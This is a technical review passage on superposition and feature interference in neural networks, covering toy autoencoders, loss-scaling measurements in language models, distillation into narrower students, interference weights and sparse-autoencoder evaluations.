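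Real correlations are more specific. For example, "December" makes "Christmas" more likely but barely changes the probability of "barometric". Cowsik and colleagues suggest studying data whose correlations follow a sparse graph, in which each feature is linked to only a few others. They did not carry out the analysis, but it might be manageable. The interference at output i would split into a few terms from linked features, which carry information about x_i, and a sum of many terms from the rest, which would still act as Gaussian noise. One would then optimise the weights on the few linked features along with a, b and σ.

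Weights from related features can be useful. Suppose features are either 0 or 1, feature i has gain 1, and ten related features each have a weight of 0.1 onto its output. If five of them are active whenever feature i is, they add 0.5 to the output. They add the same 0.5 when they are active without feature i, so the network needs a bias of −0.5 to avoid a false positive. The output is then 1 when feature i is active with five related features and 0.5 when it is active alone.

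Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found this behaviour when they trained the tied ReLU autoencoder on words. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, so the true features and their correlations were known.

When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network hardly reproduced it. In real text, the network explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it. The network reconstructed "Christmas" as 0.2 when it appeared alone and as a value closer to 1 when it appeared with words such as "December". When related words appeared without the target word, the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive.

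The linear network shows why overlap can help. If the data lie in an m-dimensional subspace, projecting onto it reproduces every input exactly, even though each feature's gain P_ii is below 1. The interference at output i equals (1 − P_ii)x_i, the missing part of the signal. Prieto and colleagues call a feature linearly superposed if it overlaps with others and a linear decoder can still recover it. Text data lie only approximately in a low-dimensional subspace, so the ReLU still has to remove the remaining errors.

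The network relies more on shared directions when the layer is narrow. In a synthetic example with 12 features correlated in a circle, like the months of the year, the ReLU network arranged them in a circle for widths below 6, as a linear network would. For widths from 6 to 10 it arranged them in opposed pairs, and at 12 each feature had its own dimension. In the word networks, related words formed clear clusters at a width of 200 and weaker ones at 800.

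Weight decay brought the clusters back at 800. The squared lengths of the feature directions add up to m in a projection, but to n if every feature has a direction of length one, so a penalty on length favours the projection. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, weight decay made networks drop features. The features there were independent, so there were no shared directions that could have preserved several at once.

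At a width of 800, Prieto and colleagues classified the 522 most frequent words as linearly superposed and 4,073 as needing the ReLU, using a threshold of one half for the explained variance. The count of 522 is weak evidence for useful interference. One small overlap is enough to meet the definition, so a word with almost a whole dimension to itself also counts, and there are more than enough dimensions for 522 such words. "Beatles" is better evidence, because context improves its reconstruction, which otherwise fails. Clusters also don't show that the network reproduces the words in them, because words with less than 30% of their variance explained formed meaningful clusters too.

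### Which results need identical features

The central limit theorem does not require equal frequencies. For rare features, the variance and third moment of each interference term are both proportional to p_j. If the overlaps are evenly spread, the Lyapunov ratio is therefore still about 1.3 divided by the square root of the mean number of active features. The table lists what the main results require and how those results change when frequencies differ.

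| Result | What it needs | Independent features of unequal frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian interference | many active features and small overlaps | still holds |
| Loss of one output from its gain, bias and σ | Gaussian interference independent of x_i | holds, with separate values for each feature |
| Lower bound on interference | rank of at most m | holds, and has a weighted form |
| Loss roughly proportional to 1/m | small overlaps and a direction for every feature | holds in experiments up to α of about 1.5 |
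| One gain, bias and σ for the whole network | identical features | holds at most within groups of equal frequency |
| Critical width of about 1.3 np ln(1/p) | identical features | the critical width is larger |

Correlations between specific features are a more serious problem for the theory than unequal frequencies. When related features tend to occur together, the interference at output i has a higher mean if feature i is active than if it is absent. The variance of the interference then no longer determines the loss, and the W with the least interference may not be the best.

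## Measurements in language models and lessons for interpretability

Nobody has a list of the features in a language model, so researchers testing these results on one have to choose a stand-in. Liu and colleagues used tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used directions found by a sparse autoencoder. In both studies the loss falls as models get wider, roughly as expected, but neither shows that interference between features is the cause.

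### Overlaps and loss in four model families

The last step of a language model multiplies the final hidden vector by a matrix with one row per token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. If tokens are the features, each row is a feature's direction, m is the dimension of the hidden vector, and n is the vocabulary size, which is usually more than fifty thousand.

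Liu and colleagues examined these matrices in OPT (125 million to 66 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion), Pythia (70 million to 12 billion) and the four sizes of GPT-2. No token had a row of length zero, and the typical length hardly changed with width. After they scaled all rows to length one, the mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, though the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

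This agrees with the theory but is a weak test, because random directions also have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. With 50,000 tokens and 1,000 dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 0.00100 for random directions, and the smallest possible value is 0.00098. When n is much larger than m, the reciprocal of the mean squared overlap is an effective number of dimensions that the rows spread over. The measurement therefore shows that wider models spread their tokens over proportionally more dimensions.

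The row lengths are also weaker evidence than they would be in the autoencoder, where a length near zero means that the network has dropped the feature. A language model has another reason to give every token a nonzero row. If a token's row were zero, its score would always be zero, and the model couldn't lower the token's probability in contexts where it doesn't fit. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for why language models keep all their tokens without the weight-growth rule that their toy networks needed.

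For the loss, they ran each model on four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^α + L₀,

with the same C and α for all models and a separate offset L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of model family and collection. The offset covers whatever width can't reduce, such as the real unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width divides the first term by about 1.9.

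They also derived an exponent for the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to measure how loss depends on model size and training data. In these models the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, where m is the width, and the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35. The loss therefore falls as 1/m^0.88, with an uncertainty of ±0.06 in the exponent. This exponent and the earlier one are both close to 1, though each is about two standard errors below it.

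The exponents are evidence against one alternative, that language models keep only the most frequent tokens, as the toy networks with weak superposition did with their features. Token frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, so the loss exponent would then be near zero.

But larger models are also deeper. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the number of layers, so if it grows as m^2.5, depth grows as about √m. If loss fell as the inverse square of depth, for reasons unrelated to superposition, it would also appear to fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth could contribute a term of similar size. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where designers have mainly added layers.

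The step from overlaps to loss is also uncertain. The derivation assumes that the hidden vector has length one and points exactly along the correct token's row. If the overlaps produce only small scores for the wrong tokens, the loss contains a term proportional to the squared overlaps. But in real models, the final normalisation layer typically produces vectors of length about √m, before a learned rescaling. This extra length could cancel the 1/√m decline in the overlaps, so that the wrong tokens' scores would not shrink with width.

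### Distillation into narrower models

Sarkar and Deka varied width while keeping depth fixed. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The teacher was Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers of width 1,024. The five students had the same depth and vocabulary but widths from 128 to 1,024. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when student and teacher predict identical probabilities.

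To predict this loss, Sarkar and Deka needed the number of features in the teacher and how often each is active, so they trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Each dictionary had 32,768 latents, and they counted those active on more than one token in 100,000. Layer 12 had 28,665 such latents, about 218 of them active at a time, so the mean activation probability was p = 0.0076.

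They assumed that a layer of width m can hold m/(p ln(1/p)) features and that the student drops the least important ones. Representing F features then takes a width of

Fp ln(1/p),

which is also the rough critical width that Guo and colleagues derived for the autoencoder. For layer 12 it gives 1,065 dimensions, slightly more than the teacher has. The other two layers give 1,147 and 1,186. With the corrected constant of 1.3 for equal features, the figure for layer 12 would be about 1,400.

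| Student width | Parameters | Latents the student should keep | Final loss per token, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 3,446 | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 6,892 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 13,784 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 20,676 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 27,568 | 0.586 |

The predicted loss is the total mean squared activation of the dropped latents. Multiplied by 8.97 and added to a constant of 0.623, it matches the five measurements with an R² of 0.993. This is only limited support for the prediction, because many smooth curves fit five steadily falling points. A constant plus a multiple of 1/m gives an R² of 0.98, and so does a straight line in log m. Sarkar and Deka also fit a power law with an exponent of 0.47 and a constant of only 0.13, which gives an R² of 0.998. The data therefore don't determine how much of the loss depends on width.

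They attribute the loss of 0.586 at full width to an architectural baseline that more width can't reduce. But a student with the teacher's architecture could copy the teacher's weights and reach a loss of zero, so the remaining loss must come from training. The students saw about 490 million tokens, compared with roughly 300 billion for the teacher. Training the narrowest student for a third longer lowered its loss by only 2.8%, but a model's loss can fall slowly before it reaches its minimum.

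The predicted width also depends on how the sparse autoencoder is trained. Fp is the mean number of active latents, so the formula for layer 12 is 218 × ln(28,665/218). A stronger sparsity penalty that halved the number of active latents without changing the total would lower the prediction to about 610 dimensions. For layer 8, the paper gives the mean number of active latents as 235 in a table and about 7,400 in the text. Using the second number would raise the prediction from 1,147 to over 10,000.

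The most direct test would be to check whether narrow students lose the features they should drop according to the theory. Sarkar and Deka tested six broad properties, such as whether a text is French or contains code. A linear classifier could detect all six in the student of width 128 almost as well as in the teacher, with a mean change of 1.3 percentage points. They suggest that each property depends on hundreds of latents, and that enough of them survive for the classifier to detect it. But a student that represented every feature a little less accurately might give the same result.

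### Telling meaningful weights from incidental ones

In the symmetric solution, each off-diagonal weight contributes to the interference, but its particular value has no meaning. Cowsik and colleagues hope their example will help researchers recognise when not to analyse individual weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal Anthropic note by Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), treats this as a practical problem. If features overlap in two layers, almost every feature in one layer has some connection to almost every feature in the next, and many of these connections are side effects of the overlap.

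Olah and colleagues define interference in two ways. The first is the difference between an observed weight and its ideal value, the weight the model would have if its features didn't need to share dimensions. Under the second, a weight is meaningful if setting it alone to zero makes the loss clearly worse.

Both definitions work well for the symmetric autoencoder. Its ideal matrix is the identity, so every off-diagonal weight is interference. Removing one from a network with 512 features reduces the interference variance at one output by about 1/511, which should lower the loss slightly. Removing a diagonal weight deletes a feature. Each off-diagonal weight does harm, but a network of the same width can't remove them all because W has limited rank.

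The loss test needs a cutoff, and a fixed cutoff misses rare features. Olah and colleagues use 0.0001 in their toy model. If a feature is active with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and its active values are uniform on [0, 1], deleting it adds at most about 0.00003 to the squared error, so even its diagonal weight would count as interference. A fairer test would divide the change in loss by how often the feature is active.

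Another approach is to compare two networks trained from different random seeds. In a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, the meaningful weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With language models, one would first have to match the features of the two networks, which is difficult when the features are estimates.

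Ignoring small weights would be simpler but can fail, because meaningful and incidental weights can overlap in size. Olah and colleagues found this overlap in a second toy model they built, which has 128 features in 16 dimensions and outputs that each depend on several inputs. They report similar overlap in a one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64 text. Calculating the exact effect of every weight is impractical with tens of millions of features, because the number of weights grows as the square of the number of features. As alternatives that need less computation, they tried measures that take into account how often a weight has an effect and how large the effect is. Some of these looked promising for finding the weights that matter most to the loss.

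Correlations between features make the size of a weight even less reliable. Another of the note's examples has two groups of 100 features, and features from different groups are never active together. The weights between groups vary more than those within a group, and some are strongly negative. The negative weights do no harm, because the ReLU removes negative interference on absent features. But a small weight between related features can be useful, as when "December" helps a network reconstruct "Christmas".

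The Persian rug experiment suggests testing a whole group of weights by replacing them with others that have the same statistics and satisfy the same rank limit. If the loss stays the same, the network's performance did not depend on the specific original values. Unlike removing weights one at a time, this test can detect a group that matters only jointly.

The results of all these tests depend on the inputs, because an adversary can choose features whose interference adds up instead of cancelling. Olah and colleagues mention the hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples. They think alignment research can probably ignore these weights but aren't fully convinced.

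### Can a better activation function improve sparse autoencoders?

Sparse autoencoders usually have a one-step encoder, like the second half of the toy network. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that the usual ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK encoders each perform one step of an iterative sparse-coding algorithm. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, and TopK keeps only the k largest.

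Cowsik and colleagues conclude that changes of this kind can help only modestly. They attribute most of the error to the values of the features, not to which features are active. The toy model only partly supports this. In the earlier example of a hard threshold at ρ = 0.05, missed features accounted for most of the loss.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) compared activation functions on GPT-2 and GPT-4. With the same number of active latents, TopK reconstructed the activations more accurately than ReLU and about as well as a gated encoder, which selects latents and estimates their values separately. The advantage over ReLU grew with the size of the dictionary. This result doesn't directly contradict the theory, because the theory's bounds concern a fixed set of known features.

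They also ran an experiment that separates errors in values from errors in selection. They kept the encoder's choice of active latents and adjusted only the values to minimise the reconstruction error. This noticeably improved both kinds of autoencoder, so the original values were inaccurate. But it closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The rest must come from which latents are active or from the directions in the dictionary.

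The adjustment tended to increase the activations in the ReLU autoencoders but not in the TopK ones. The ReLU autoencoders train with a penalty on the sum of their activations, which shrinks every activation. Some of the advantage of TopK therefore comes from not needing this penalty, which the toy autoencoder also lacks.

If an encoder used the true directions and selected exactly the right features, this adjustment would leave no error. When there are fewer active features than dimensions, the activation vector normally determines their values through linear equations. Any remaining error must come from wrong latents, inaccurate directions or parts of the activation that aren't a sparse sum of features.

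#### Experiments with known features

With synthetic data, the true features are known, so one can check directly whether a sparse autoencoder recovers them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions at random. Each was active with probability 0.00625, so 20 were active on average. They trained four architectures with the right number of latents and the right number of active ones. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One of these, BatchTopK, found only 3 of the 3,200 features, although it differs from TopK only in choosing the largest values across a whole batch of inputs.

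A small change to the activation function can therefore make a large difference to feature learning. This experiment is also near the limit of what a one-step decoder can do, since np ln(1/p) is 101, almost exactly the width. The main difficulty at this width is choosing the right features. By the Gaussian approximation, even a decoder that had the true directions and kept the 20 largest outputs would find only about seven of the 20 active features.

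When Korznikov and colleagues gave the features very unequal frequencies, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three recovered 7–9%, mostly the most frequent ones. All four explained about 71% of the variance.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. The features had correlations and hierarchies such as "dog" and "golden retriever", and about 34 were active at a time. JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well, which fits the view that such choices matter little. A Matryoshka autoencoder, which also has to reconstruct the input from smaller parts of its dictionary, detected active features best. Its F1 score was 0.88 (1 means no missed features and no false detections).

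Logistic regression, trained on the true labels of the 4,096 most frequent features, scored 0.974. The two scores don't cover exactly the same features, but the comparison is still useful because both methods decode in one step. A single linear map followed by a threshold can therefore detect these features well. The sparse autoencoders fell short mainly because they had to learn the directions without labels, with only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features.

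The theory suggests replacing the one-step encoder with an iterative one. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* tested more powerful encoders on small synthetic problems and on GPT-2. These encoders inferred the active features more accurately with little extra computation, and on GPT-2 their latents were more interpretable.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that matching pursuit gave the best reconstruction but learned poor features. This algorithm picks the latent that best matches the input, subtracts its contribution and repeats. When they packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but the features it learned got worse. With a learned dictionary, a powerful encoder can combine wrong directions into a good approximation of the activations.

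#### Where the analogy is weak

The toy network's loss compares each output with the true value of a known feature, so a wrong feature always counts as an error. A sparse autoencoder is trained without the true features, and its loss only measures how well it reconstructs the activation vector, so it can do well with wrong features. On real activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues found that autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on standard tests. Good scores on those tests therefore don't show that an activation function has found the right features.

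The toy network also trains its compression and decoder together, so gradient descent can arrange the directions to suit a ReLU. A sparse autoencoder has to decode directions that a language model learned for use in its own later layers. Finally, the toy features are independent. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations in their data, the autoencoders explained more of the variance but detected features slightly less well, probably because single latents began to mix related features.

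The evidence supports Cowsik and colleagues' claim in its original setting, where the directions are known and the layer is wide enough. For sparse autoencoders trained on language models, finding the right latents is at least as large a problem as estimating their values.

### How networks might compute with inexact values

A language model also has to use the features in its own layers. If one linear map and a ReLU always leave errors, those errors will tend to grow over a long computation. Cowsik and colleagues propose that a network must do at least one of four things: compute on overlapping features without separating them first, separate them over several layers, use only simple computations, or correct errors along the way.

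Errors are easy to correct in features that are either on or off. With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.2, the interference on such a feature has a standard deviation of 0.063. A threshold halfway between off and on is almost eight standard deviations from either value, so a layer could restore the exact values almost every time. Graded values have no such gaps. If they are uniform on [0, 1], the interference at this width has a standard deviation of 0.037, and ten layers each adding independent interference of this size would leave an error of about 0.12.

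A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, may avoid some of this. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, so the layers in between don't have to decode and re-encode a feature for a later layer to read it. Interference then enters mainly when a layer reads the feature.

The network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim studied, in which features share neurons, is a small example of computing without separating features first. But it has only one hidden layer, so it doesn't show how errors build up in a deep network.

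Computing features also takes more width than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of yes-or-no tasks with sparse inputs. A fixed-depth network that can compute every task in such a family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers. A layer wide enough for the autoencoder to represent all its features may therefore be too narrow to compute new ones.

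Language models are sensitive to some errors in their activations. When Gao and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million latents, the loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. Later layers evidently couldn't correct the errors. But these errors include missing features, whereas ordinary interference is already present in the activations the model learned to use. To test for error correction more directly, one could add a small amount of a single feature's direction at one layer and measure whether its effect fades or grows in later layers.
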